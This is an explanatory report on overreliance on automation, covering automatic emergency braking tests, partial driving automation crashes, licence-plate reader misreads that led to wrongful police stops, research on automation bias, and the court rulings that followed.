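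A more critical explanation is that carmakers built these systems only to pass the tests. The standard in the industry's 2016 promise to fit AEB was very low. According to IIHS, a car could meet it by slowing by at least 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph, so a car that hit the target at 15 mph in the faster test could pass. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, later argued that the cars NHTSA tested in 2023 had been designed only to meet that standard.

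The Alliance was arguing that the tests did not justify a tougher federal rule, so it had a reason to stress how little the cars were built to do. In its reply, NHTSA (2024) said that one of the cars met the new requirements anyway and cost less than the average new car. The Alliance pointed out that even this car failed some runs in the hardest condition.

Carmakers seem to respond to ratings. When NHTSA began to recommend cars with a form of AEB called crash imminent braking, fewer than 5% of vehicles had a system that met its criteria. More than 80% of 2023 models did, according to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025). The agency attributes the increase to the checkmarks it gives to cars that pass, but the industry's promise took effect over the same years, so the checkmarks can't explain all of it.

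IIHS replaced its test in April 2024 because most cars were passing it and serious crashes were still happening at higher speeds. The new test uses a stationary car, motorcycle or truck trailer. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reports runs at 31, 37 and 43 mph. Only one of the first ten small SUVs tested, the Subaru Forester, earned a good rating, according to IIHS (2024). Even the cars rated marginal did better than the old test required for its highest rating.

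Claims Journal's *IIHS Test Shows Automakers Making Strides on Front Crash Prevention* (2025) reports that 22 of the latest 30 vehicles had earned a good or acceptable rating by February 2025. These were different kinds of vehicles from the first ten, so the two results don't measure progress directly. NHTSA's reply to the carmakers gives a better comparison. The share of cars that avoided a stationary car at 43.5 mph in every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in the 2024 model year.

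That is a large improvement for one year. IIHS says manufacturers responded to the challenge, but they must have designed most 2024 models before IIHS launched the test in April 2024. Carmakers may have anticipated the test, or the technology may have been improving anyway. Safety awards are unlikely to explain the improvement, because IIHS did not count the new test toward its 2025 awards.

Improving a car to pass a test isn't gaming the test if the car also becomes safer on the road. The record of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in preventing rear-end crashes suggests that cars that did well on the old tests were also safer in real traffic.

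A sharp drop in performance just above the test speed could mean that a system was tuned to the test, but physics can produce much the same pattern, because a faster car must recognize obstacles from farther away. Changing the scene while keeping the speed the same would reveal more. In the new IIHS test, a Honda CR-V stopped or nearly stopped for the car target in every run but did not slow consistently for the motorcycle at 43 mph. AAA's 2026 intersection tests showed a similar gap between the standardized left turns and turns by the other car.

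We would expect both results if engineers had concentrated on familiar tests, but also if motorcycles and turning cars are harder to recognize. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* describes motorcycles as a continuing challenge for some systems. It also reports that most poorly rated cars failed to slow enough even for a car at 37 mph, so their problems weren't limited to unusual targets.

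Ford's decision to have cruise control ignore some stationary vehicles above 65 mph may also reflect design for the tests. Even Euro NCAP's tests of braking with cruise control on went no higher than 56 mph, so the decision could not have lowered the car's rating. But the risk of phantom braking is a good explanation for the decision, and there is no evidence that Ford chose the limit with ratings in mind. Carmakers clearly pay attention to tests, but the two Mach-E crashes don't show that they gave up safety on the road for better scores.

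### The federal braking standard

The 2024 federal rule on automatic braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), closes much of the gap in the tests. Cars must avoid touching vehicles ahead at up to 62 mph and pedestrians at up to about 45 mph. Carmakers asked NHTSA to let cars touch the target at low speed, and to let them pass each test by succeeding in, for example, five of seven attempts. NHTSA refused both requests. It also refused to allow a dedicated off switch like the one in the 2022 Mach-E.

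A car that braked at everything would pass a standard that tested only for missed hazards, so FMVSS 127 also includes two tests for false activation. Two scenes on a track can't represent all the shadows, signs and overpasses that cause phantom braking, so a car could pass both tests and still brake needlessly on the road.

The standard is also weak at the speeds of the two Mach-E crashes. Between 62 and 90 mph, AEB must activate when a collision is imminent, but the rule sets no minimum speed reduction. NHTSA declined to define "imminent" and says its performance test does not evaluate when braking begins. A carmaker could in principle comply with a system that, at 74 mph, starts braking too late to make much difference. But if the Ford had been traveling at the Philadelphia work zone's 45 mph limit, the standard would have required it to avoid the Elantra completely.

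The 2029 deadline for major carmakers still applies unless NHTSA adopts its proposed delay. The proposal is open to public comment for 60 days and would give small carmakers until September 2032. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation has also asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. That case was on hold while the government prepared its proposal, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

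In 2024 NHTSA cited the jump from 10% to 56% as evidence that carmakers could comply by 2029, but it now points to the trouble 2025 models had in its preliminary tests. Both results can be correct, because the jump was measured at 43.5 mph and the standard goes up to 62 mph. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group Perez quotes, calls the delay "particularly confounding" when the government is also speeding up approval of driverless cars that depend on automatic braking.

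NHTSA has also postponed its tougher NCAP ratings, from 2026 to 2027 models. The Alliance complained that the new pass-or-fail ratings give carmakers little reason to make small improvements. The complaint has some merit, since a car that barely passes gets the same checkmark as one that passes easily. NHTSA answered that earlier checkmarks had worked and that buyers could compare cars by how many each had earned.

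### A matching plate as a proxy for a wanted car

A plate reader alerts police when the text from a camera matches the text on a hotlist. Police want to know whether they should be looking for this vehicle now. The documented stops include all three kinds of failure.

Most misreads are noise. In Sherwood, the couple would have driven on if the camera had read the last letter correctly. In Aurora the target was wrong, because the software compared the plate number without the state. In the rental car case, conditions changed. A match was a good sign that police wanted the car until they recovered it, but the car stayed on the hotlist afterward.

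Most of these failures can be explained without Goodhart's law, but plate swapping may be an exception. Police search for the plate, so a thief can hide a stolen car by putting another plate on it. A thief who does this is deliberately gaming the search. Police in Los Angeles and Seattle have found swapped plates, and the practice can turn a stranger into a suspect, as it did in Seattle. But thieves could swap plates long before police had cameras. To show that the cameras made swapping more common, researchers would have to compare how often it happened before and after a city installed them.

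Police can also enter variants of a plate, and vendors can make their software match plates loosely. Both practices help the system miss fewer wanted cars, but they make a match weaker evidence that police want the car. This counts as a mild Goodhart effect, because officers and vendors can foresee the extra false alerts and may think them worthwhile.

### Arrests as a proxy for public safety

Police departments and vendors often defend plate readers with counts of the results they helped produce, such as the arrests in San Diego's annual report or the recovered cars in Flock's survey of police agencies.

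These numbers can rise without making anyone safer. The Arizona auto-theft unit recovered more vehicles when it used plate readers, but theft did not fall. The recoveries helped the cars' owners, but they were a poor measure of whether the readers deterred thieves.

The Arizona result shows a gap between the count and the goal, but not that anyone widened it by trying to raise the count. Showing that would require evidence of quotas, payments tied to alerts, or stops that rose once a contract depended on them, and the cases described so far contain none of these. Oak Park is a counterexample, because its oversight board judged the cameras by whether they had helped investigations.

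The more immediate problem with these counts is that they leave out wrongful stops, so a city council usually sees the arrests without them. A simple count of arrests can even include mistakes as successes. The three people arrested in the wrong Alfa Romeo would add three to San Diego's total unless someone removed them.

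## Why do officers and drivers trust a wrong output?

Overreliance takes two forms. *Automation bias* means acting on a system's output without properly weighing the other evidence, as the officers in Sherwood did when they handcuffed a couple whose plate differed from the stolen one by one letter. *Complacency* means ceasing to watch a system that needs watching, as a driver does who reads a phone while the car steers. Plate-reader cases mostly show automation bias, because an alert gives an officer something definite to act on, while crashes with partial automation mostly show complacency. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver wasn't watching when her Ford failed to recognize the car ahead, and the system had given her no wrong instruction to act on.

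*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on both problems and argues that they share a cause. People have limited attention and move it away from whatever a machine seems to be handling. The review found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably removed them.

### Laboratory experiments

Much of the later work on complacency builds on an experiment in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers in a simulated cockpit steered and managed the fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions while software monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch the faults that the software missed.

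The software's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at either 87.5% or about 56%, and switched between those two levels every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with constant reliability caught about 33% of the faults that the software missed, while those with changing reliability caught 82%. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught missed faults very efficiently whichever software they had.

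Complacency therefore depended on a predictable system and on having something else to do. Partial automation on a highway is predictable, and a phone or navigation screen gives the driver something else to do. But the volunteers were required to do their other tasks, whereas drivers choose theirs. The volunteers also encountered a failure every few minutes. A driver may go years without one, which probably increases complacency, although fear of a crash should reduce it.

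Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied wrong advice as well as missed events in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Eighty students performed a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions. All had gauges they knew to be completely reliable. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. These figures cover only the moments when the aid was wrong, so it could still have been useful overall.

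Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias* (1998). Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a message wrongly reported that it was on fire, even though the other instruments showed nothing unusual. Most later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. Police officers may misremember in the same way, and their reports are often the only record of what they checked.

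Checking a plate is a visual judgment, and the nearest well-studied equivalent is probably reading an X-ray. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists a suggested rating for each mammogram and told them it came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

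Training people to use AI doesn't seem to be enough either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had completed such training, and gave them advice from a language model on six clinical cases. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

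Experiments on police officers are rare, and apparently none has been published in which officers check plate-reader alerts. For *"Just Like I Thought"*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) surveyed 124 Dutch officers and gave them recommendations from an AI system. The officers were more willing to trust and follow a recommendation that agreed with their own first judgment, and explaining the recommendation made no difference. An officer usually has no opinion about a car before the alert arrives, so this result does little to explain why officers believe alerts. But it may help explain why an officer who already thinks a car is stolen gives little weight to evidence that it isn't.

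A small experiment shows how much an expectation can affect trained fingerprint examiners. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006), five examiners each looked at a pair of prints that they had declared a match about five years earlier. The researchers falsely told them that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match, even though they were experienced, had plenty of time and were looking at the same prints. Five people are too few to estimate how common the effect is, and the misleading information came from a person instead of a machine.

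### The stop in Gunnison, Colorado

Shortly after midnight on September 27, 2026, Kimberly Yadon was driving her 15-year-old daughter and the daughter's friend home from a homecoming bonfire. A Gunnison police officer received a Flock alert on his work phone about a stolen vehicle. The plate in the alert differed from Yadon's by one character. The officer wrote in his report that the picture was blurry because it was dark, and that the third character looked to him like a K, matching the car he saw. This account is from The Denver Focal's *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026), which draws on the police report and body camera video.

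The officer asked dispatch to run the plate, and dispatch found no record of a stolen car. He asked for another search with the letter O in place of a zero, which also found nothing. He kept following the car, with two sheriff's deputies behind him, and decided to make a felony stop.

Yadon pulled into a ditch. The officer drew his handgun and ordered the passengers out one at a time, then recognized the daughter from his work at her school and lowered the gun. "This will probably be the wrong vehicle," he told the deputies. One replied that he had run the same search and also found no record. After Yadon drove away, dispatch told the officer that the stolen plate belonged to a trailer.

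How much should the first search have changed the officer's mind? Suppose the alert has a probability *q* of being right before the search, and that dispatch fails to find a record for a wanted car with probability *m*. Suppose also that dispatch never finds a record for an unwanted car. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the car is wanted after a search that finds nothing is

**(q × m) ÷ (q × m + 1 − q)**

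Nobody has published *q* for Gunnison, but figures from Roseville and Seattle give a range. At most 29% of Roseville's alerts were right, and about 81% of Seattle's were not recorded as misreads. The values of *m* are guesses.

| Chance the alert is right before the search | Dispatch misses 2% of wanted cars | Dispatch misses 20% of wanted cars |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 1% | 8% |
| 81% | 8% | 46% |

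The car would still have had close to an even chance of being wanted only in the last case. The officer might have believed something like that. Local hotlists can contain plates that are missing from the national database, and a clerk can enter an O for a 0. His second search was a sensible way to check for a typing error. When it also found nothing, most of the ordinary reasons to keep suspecting Yadon were gone.

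The officer had apparently checked only the plate as he read it on the car. If he had also checked the plate in the alert, he would have learned that he was looking for a trailer.

Automation bias fits these events well, since the officer looked for contrary evidence, found it and still acted on the alert, but it may not be the whole explanation. Yadon, who is white, and her daughter, who is Black, both question whether race was a factor. The officer patted down only the friend, a 15-year-old Black boy. A single stop can't show how much each kind of bias contributed.

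Two days later, the Gunnison Police Department said it had identified significant concerns about the stop. The department has since apologized and stopped responding to Flock alerts, according to The Denver Focal.

### Do officers make the required checks?

Police departments have had rules against acting on an unchecked alert for years. Seattle requires officers to compare the picture with the hotlist entry, including the state, and to confirm the hit by radio or computer before they act. Oakland had a similar rule, according to the *Privacy Advisory Commission Regular Meeting Agenda* (2021). Fort Collins Police Services, in Colorado, calls an alert a "shoulder tap" and requires officers to decide from their own observations whether they have grounds for a stop. The Los Angeles policy, as quoted by 404 Media, is less strict and requires officers only "to attempt to verify" an alert before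 a stop.

A database search can catch a camera's misreading only if the officer reads the plate from the car. In Sherwood, a search for APX 55Y, the plate in the alert, would have confirmed that the plate was stolen. That result would have seemed to support the stop, even though the search used the number the camera had misread.

The order of the checks matters too. In August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, received an alert for a vehicle linked to a homicide in Milwaukee and a suspect believed to be armed. They made a high-risk stop on the interstate and detained two people. They learned only "upon further investigation" that Milwaukee police were no longer interested in the vehicle or its occupants (Brookfield Police Department, 2026). The alert was probably correct when it was created. A call to Milwaukee could have cleared the car before the stop, but the officers would have had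 to keep a possible murder suspect in sight while they waited for an answer.

Nobody knows how often officers nationwide skip these checks. The best figure comes from Seattle, where officers followed the rules in 82 of 89 sampled reports, and the Seattle Office of Inspector General concluded that they generally complied. The sample supports that conclusion, but police wrote the reports themselves, so the reports are better evidence of whether officers recorded a check than of whether they looked carefully.

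The Sherwood stop shows how large that difference can be. In his incident report, which Carscoops later obtained, the officer wrote that he had visually confirmed the plate before the stop, and he also blamed the border around it. An auditor counting completed checks would include this one. We can't tell from the report whether he glanced at the plate and saw the letter he expected, or remembered a check he never made, like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire.

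404 Media says that verification in Los Angeles "often does not happen", but the passages it quotes from the city's review don't include a rate. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General found that the department does not fully or accurately document what officers do after an alert, and recommended a standard way to record these stops. Until the department adopts one, no one can calculate how often officers skip the check.

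The evidence that checks work is encouraging but limited. Roseville police report no stops from misreads, and without checks, at least some of the city's false alerts would almost certainly have led to one. But no study has randomly assigned officers to different ways of checking, so we don't know whether looking at the photograph, calling another agency or looking at the car catches the most errors. Police could find out by occasionally sending officers a false alert as a test and canceling it before any stop. Airports similarly add images of weapons to the X-rays of harmless bags to see whether screeners notice.

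### How drivers behave when the car steers

Researchers can use cameras to record how people behave in everyday traffic. In *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (2019), Gaspar and Carney followed ten people who commuted for a week in a Tesla with Autopilot. With the system on, the drivers took longer single glances away from the road than when they drove themselves.

*A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) examined 290 occasions when drivers took over from Autopilot on a highway. Drivers looked at the road less, and at things unrelated to driving more, before taking over than afterward. Part of this difference may arise because drivers often take over for an exit or heavy traffic, which would attract attention in any car. People also tend to use partial automation on easy roads, where they might look away more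 even without it.

Following drivers for longer avoids some of this problem. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts. Ten had a Volvo with adaptive cruise control and a lane-centering system called Pilot Assist, and ten had a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control only. After a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Once they were used to the system, they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

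The change over the month is good evidence that the drivers learned to trust the system, because the same drivers used the same system throughout. But the study had only ten drivers, and some of the change could have come from growing comfort with a borrowed car or with the researchers' cameras.

Drivers also learn how the safeguards work. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy calls the results of a 2024 study by IIHS and MIT "extremely concerning". In that study, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and triggered 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. After the first week, initial reminders became more common, but warnings that escalated because the driver had not responded became far less common.

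Homendy thinks drivers answered the warnings faster because they had learned the sequence, and that they used the gaps between warnings for other things. The increase in first reminders supports this reading over the alternative, that the warnings worked, because drivers who had started to watch the road properly should have needed fewer of them. Reagan and colleagues' later comparison of an older and a newer steering system also supports Homendy's reading.

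### The crashes the NTSB blamed on overreliance

The NTSB (2026) said when it announced its findings on the two BlueCruise crashes that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both. In the report, the NTSB is more cautious about the Philadelphia crash. It names impairment, speeding and disengagement from driving as factors that may have affected one another, and says the disengagement was likely due to phone use and overreliance.

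The Philadelphia crash is therefore weak evidence about trust in automation. A drunk driver doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone at three in the morning might have crashed in a car with no automation. BlueCruise could still have made matters worse by steering well enough for her to hold a phone. It also lets drivers set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit, which makes it easy to speed for a long time.

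The San Antonio crash is better evidence. The board found that the driver was distracted by the center screen, relied too much on the automation and failed to monitor it. Drivers who follow directions on a screen also crash in ordinary cars, so the distraction alone doesn't prove overreliance. The board's main evidence for overreliance is how little he looked at the road in the last half minute, after two alerts. The on-road studies make it plausible that he would have looked more if he had been steering.

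Homendy lists four earlier crashes in which overreliance played a role, all involving Teslas on Autopilot: Williston, Florida, in 2016; Culver City and Mountain View, California, in 2018; and Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. In Williston, the car hit a truck that was crossing the highway. The driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The Delray Beach crash was very similar, except that the driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds before it.

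In the 1993 experiment, performance got much worse after about 20 minutes, which could suggest that complacency comes from getting tired of watching. The Delray Beach driver had no time to get tired in those ten seconds, so if he overrelied on Autopilot, he had probably learned to trust it on earlier trips.

These crash findings show how overreliance can kill. But investigators never see the many trips on which a driver looked away and nothing happened, so they can't use these findings to estimate how much overreliance raises the risk per mile.

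### Trust, time pressure or procedure?

Trusting a system that is usually right is reasonable, and a driver's own experience gives little reason to stop. Suppose a system dangerously fails to respond to an obstacle once every M miles on average. The chance that a driver sees no such failure in d miles is

**e^(−d/M)**

If M is 100,000 miles, a driver who covers 10,000 miles a year with the system has a 90% chance of seeing no failure in the first year and a 61% chance of seeing none in five years. Most drivers would conclude that the system doesn't fail. Yet with millions of such drivers, dangerous failures would happen every day.

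Police officers get somewhat better feedback, because they usually find out whether a car they stopped was stolen. In a city like Roseville, where 71% of alerts were misreads, staff should soon learn to doubt them. An officer in a small town may see too few alerts to learn how reliable they are. This could explain why Roseville reported no wrongful stops from misreads while a small department made one after several negative searches, but two departments are too few to test the explanation.

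Training for felony stops explains why officers drew their guns better than it explains why they believed a wrong output. According to Police Magazine, police in Parker, Colorado, use these stops for suspects they believe to be armed, dangerous or fleeing a serious crime, and give commands from a distance, often with weapons drawn. After the Aurora stop, 9NEWS reported that officers there learn to make high-risk stops of suspected stolen cars, with weapons drawn and passengers face down on the ground. Aurora's chief said this was not policy and officers should use discretion.

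A stop in Frisco, Texas, had much the same result without a plate reader. An officer looked up an Arkansas plate by hand and entered "AZ", for Arizona, instead of "AR". Police then held an innocent family at gunpoint, according to AP's *Texas police officer holds innocent family at gunpoint*. Removing the cameras would not eliminate such stops, although cameras create many more chances for them than officers typing plates by hand. Holding people at gunpoint also makes each mistake more harmful, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before doing it.

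Time pressure is a good explanation for only some of the stops. In Brookfield, officers thought they were behind an armed suspect in moving traffic. In Gunnison, the officer had time for two searches and had two deputies with him. He could have kept following the car while dispatch looked up the plate in the alert. Drivers using partial automation have the opposite problem, because long uneventful stretches give them time to become absorbed in something else.

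Product names affect what people expect. *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020) asked about 2,000 American drivers what they thought was safe to do while using five driver-assistance systems, identified only by name. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. The survey measured opinions, not driving, and owners also learn about their cars in other ways. Names can't explain why individual drivers became less attentive over a month. BlueCruise has a modest name, but Ford lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and that probably shapes their expectations more than any name could.

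The design of alerts may be the easiest of these causes to fix. A stolen-vehicle alert looks equally certain whether the picture is sharp or blurred. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter reported an experiment in which 30 pilots handled icing on the aircraft better when a decision aid kept them informed of how confident it was. Plate readers could do the same by marking, for example, the third character as doubtful, which would show the officer where to look. An alert that displayed "trailer" in large letters would also have been hard to apply to Yadon's car.

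### When false alarms make people stop listening

People can also trust a system too little. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), volunteers worked on a demanding laboratory task while alarms went off, and the share of true alarms varied between groups. About 90% of the volunteers responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. For example, they answered about three in four alarms when three in four were real.

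Answering only some alarms works badly unless people can tell which ones are real. Someone who answers a random 75% of alarms will miss a quarter of the true ones and still respond to three-quarters of the false ones. A Roseville officer who responded to a random 29% of alerts would ignore 71% of the cars that police wanted. A photograph helps a great deal because it lets the officer reject individual misreads instead of ignoring alerts in general.

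Repeated alerts can have the same effect, as the researchers in Vallejo suspected. Some Los Angeles patrol cars carry two camera systems that each send an alert for the same plate, according to the LAPD inspector general. Thousands of plates there have no recorded action, which may mean that officers have stopped paying attention to alerts, but the records are too poor to confirm this.

Drivers can often switch off a system that annoys them. In *Crash Avoidance and Driver Assistance Technologies—Are They Used?* (2018), Reagan and colleagues checked nearly 1,000 cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of them, but lane-keeping and lane departure warnings were on in only 51%. Lane systems react far more often, including when a driver crosses a line on purpose, which probably explains much of the difference. The 93% figure suggests that phantom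 braking had not led many owners to turn off AEB, although the cars in the study were older than most in the federal investigations.

Some owners switch off automatic emergency braking, and Ford's design lets them keep using hands-free BlueCruise without it. A driver tired of needless stops can turn off the backup and still use the feature that makes it easier to look away. The NTSB lists this among the deficiencies in how Ford set up partial automation.

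Better sensors would reduce false alarms, but they could also make people check less. Suppose 20% of a department's alerts are false and officers catch 95% of the false ones. One alert in 100 then leads to a wrongful stop. If better cameras cut the false share to 2%, but officers come to trust them and catch only 40% of the false alerts, wrongful stops rise to 1.2 per 100 alerts. These numbers are invented, and vigilance may be unlikely to fall so steeply, but volunteers with predictable software in the 1993 experiment caught only a third of its misses.

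## Who answers for a wrongful stop?

When police stop the wrong car, courts mostly judge what the officers knew and did at the roadside. The agency that kept a faulty record and the company that made the camera have played little part in the main cases. When drivers have won money, a city or a sheriff's office has usually paid it.

Drivers usually sue under Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials for violating their constitutional rights. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and a traffic stop is a seizure. To stop a driver briefly, police need *reasonable suspicion*, meaning specific facts that suggest a crime. An arrest requires *probable cause*, a higher standard. Force is *excessive* when it goes beyond what is reasonable given the seriousness of the crime, the danger and any resistance.

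An officer who breaks these rules may still not have to pay. *Qualified immunity* protects officials from damages unless the right they violated was already clearly established. A driver can also sue the city, but *municipal liability* requires that a city policy or custom, such as poor training, caused the violation, not just that the city employed the officer.

### The Denise Green case

*Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) is the plate-reader ruling that later judges and police departments cite. It came from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.

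San Francisco trained its officers to check an alert by comparing the plate on the car with the plate in the alert and confirming that police were actually looking for that number. But the city had no rule about who should do these checks when one patrol car received the alert and another made the stop.

On the night of Green's stop, the officers in the camera car had a suspect in custody and couldn't read the blurred photograph, so they radioed the alert to their colleagues. One of them asked dispatch about the number the camera had read, and dispatch replied that it was wanted and belonged to a gray GMC truck. Sergeant Ja Han Kim then saw Green's burgundy Lexus go by. He noticed that the first three characters of its plate matched and followed her, even waiting behind her at a red light, but never read the whole plate. Kim later admitted that he would have had no grounds to stop her if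 he had read it.

In 2011, the trial judge ruled for the police without a trial. The judge thought Kim could assume that the officer in the camera car had compared the plates, since that officer had not said otherwise. This made the stop a "good faith, reasonable mistake." The judge also considered the guns and handcuffs reasonable as part of a lawful stop. Because the judge found no violation, neither Kim nor the city was liable.

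The appeals court revived the case because the judge had read the other officer's silence in favor of the police. A judge can rule for the police without a jury only if they would win even with every disputed fact read in the driver's favor. The Ninth Circuit called the judge's conclusion plausible, but said a jury could also find that Kim should have read the plate himself. He knew the wanted number belonged to a vehicle of a different make, model and color, and he had time to look.

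The city's lawyers argued that the mismatch suggested further wrongdoing, because a thief might have put stolen plates on the Lexus. That does happen, as the swapped plates in Los Angeles and Seattle show, but it would not have explained the mismatch with Green's car, because the stolen plate wasn't on it. The court said the mismatch was arguably a reason to look again, especially with a system that often made such mistakes.

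The judges added that if the officer in the camera car had compared the plates and wrongly reported a match, Kim could reasonably have relied on that report. So one officer's careless check can protect the officer who makes the stop. The careless officer might still be liable, but a driver would have to find out who made the check and what they looked at.

### Does an alert justify a stop?

The opinion states that an unconfirmed alert does not by itself create reasonable suspicion. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) said the court had "put police on notice" that they need human verification before pulling someone over.

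That is a fair warning to police, but it makes the ruling sound broader than it was. San Francisco did not dispute the point, and the court based it on evidence about the city's own training and practice. A department with looser rules could still contest the point, though that would be hard if its officers knew that the cameras often misread plates.

The court was more forceful about guns and handcuffs, saying that police ordinarily violate the Fourth Amendment when they use them on reasonable suspicion alone. It listed exceptions from an earlier case, *Washington v. Lambert*, such as when a suspect resists, police have information that the suspect is armed, or a violent crime has just happened. None of these applied to Green. The police argued that a stolen car was dangerous enough in itself to justify these measures, but the court said a jury could disagree. It also noted that the officers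 could have pointed their guns at the ground.

The court denied Green's request for a ruling in her favor and left the disputed facts to a jury, so it did not decide that Kim had violated her rights. San Francisco settled before a jury decided the case. The city paid $500,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019), which wrongly dates the stop to 2014. Green's lawyer told the ABA Journal that she had needed counseling and missed several weeks of work as a transit driver (*City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*).

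According to the Los Angeles Times, the case also prompted a review of police surveillance that led San Francisco in 2019 to ban city agencies from using facial recognition.

### Did later courts follow Green?

Later Ninth Circuit rulings have followed *Green* closely on the use of force, but they give officers more protection for the decision to detain someone, at least when police have confirmed the alert.

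The Ninth Circuit case *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024) began with the same kind of mistake, though it did not involve a plate reader. California's motor vehicle department had sent Hasmik Chinaryan's family plates that were one digit off. In June 2019, a police sergeant saw her black Suburban limousine near the place where officers had picked up a tracking signal from a similar stolen limousine. He radioed in her plate and learned that it belonged to a Dodge Ram, which nobody had reported stolen.

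About a dozen officers and a helicopter joined the stop. Police made Chinaryan lie face down on the street for more than three minutes and pointed a rifle and a shotgun toward her teenage daughter and a friend. They then learned from the vehicle identification number that the car belonged to her husband.

The trial judge granted the officers qualified immunity. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that *Green* and *Washington* had clearly established that officers can be liable for a high-risk stop based only on a reasonable suspicion of car theft. Chinaryan had obeyed every traffic law while the sergeant followed her for about ten minutes, and nothing suggested she was armed.

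Yet the city itself won, because the appeals court upheld a jury's verdict rejecting the claim that Los Angeles failed to train its officers properly. One judge would have ended the case there, reasoning that the verdict made any mistake about the officers' immunity harmless. The majority sent the claims against the officers back for a new trial. The defendants asked for a pause while they sought Supreme Court review, but the court refused, according to CPOA's *Case Summaries December 2024* (2025), a digest from a California police association.

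Two days after the ruling, the LAPD's *High-Risk Stops Based Solely on Belief That Vehicle May Be Stolen* (2024) reminded all personnel not to make a high-risk stop only because they suspect a vehicle is stolen. The San Francisco Police Department's *Ninth Circuit Opinion on Suspected Stolen Vehicle Stops* (2025) told officers that *Chinaryan* expanded on *Green* and matched their existing training. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *High-Risk Stop Tactics* (2025) warned deputies that they could be personally liable.

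It is less clear how much officers changed their behavior. A year after the LAPD's notice, its officers still used high-risk tactics in about two-thirds of the alert-related stops that ended in an arrest. Some of those officers may have had good reasons, such as a driver who tried to flee. Stops that end in an arrest are also more likely to involve real thieves, so we can't infer from this figure how police treated drivers who turned out to be innocent.

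Outside the Ninth Circuit's nine states, officers have more room to argue that the law was unclear. Aurora and Española are in the Tenth Circuit and Toledo is in the Sixth. Judges there can find *Green* persuasive but don't have to follow it, and qualified immunity depends largely on whether the law was already settled in the officer's own circuit.

### What if the officer checked and the record was wrong?

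In the Ninth Circuit's *Brown v. County of San Bernardino* (2023), police checked the plate-reader alert before stopping the driver, which nobody had done in Green's case. After the alert in Chino, California, a dispatcher ran the plate through the state's police database and contacted the county sheriff's department. Both confirmed a report that the car was stolen. Officers stopped the driver, 83-year-old Elise Brown, outside a prison. They made her kneel and handcuffed her for up to three minutes. She owned the car, and the opinion does not explain why the database listed it as stolen.

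The court gave the officers immunity on the claim of unlawful arrest. *Green* had concerned an unconfirmed alert, so the officers could not have learned from it that acting on a confirmed one might be illegal. The judges ruled only that the law wasn't clear enough to hold the officers responsible, and did not say whether the arrest was lawful.

The judges refused the officers immunity for their use of force. Brown was unarmed, weighed 117 pounds and had obeyed every instruction, so a jury could find that the officers had no reason to put her on her knees in handcuffs. The ruling is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, but it indicates how these judges treat good faith. The officers' honest belief in a wrong record helped them justify detaining Brown, but it did not help them show that she was dangerous.

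Judge Ryan Nelson agreed about the arrest but dissented about the force, and he argued the police side well. The officers had confirmed the theft report. They had held their guns in the lowered position suggested in *Green*, and they removed the handcuffs once they had verified who owned the car and checked that nobody else was inside. The trial court had also found that the prison was known for stolen vehicles and weapons. Nelson wrote that handcuffing Brown may have been unnecessary in hindsight, but that no earlier case had clearly forbidden it. He warned that the ruling could discourage police from investigating serious crimes.

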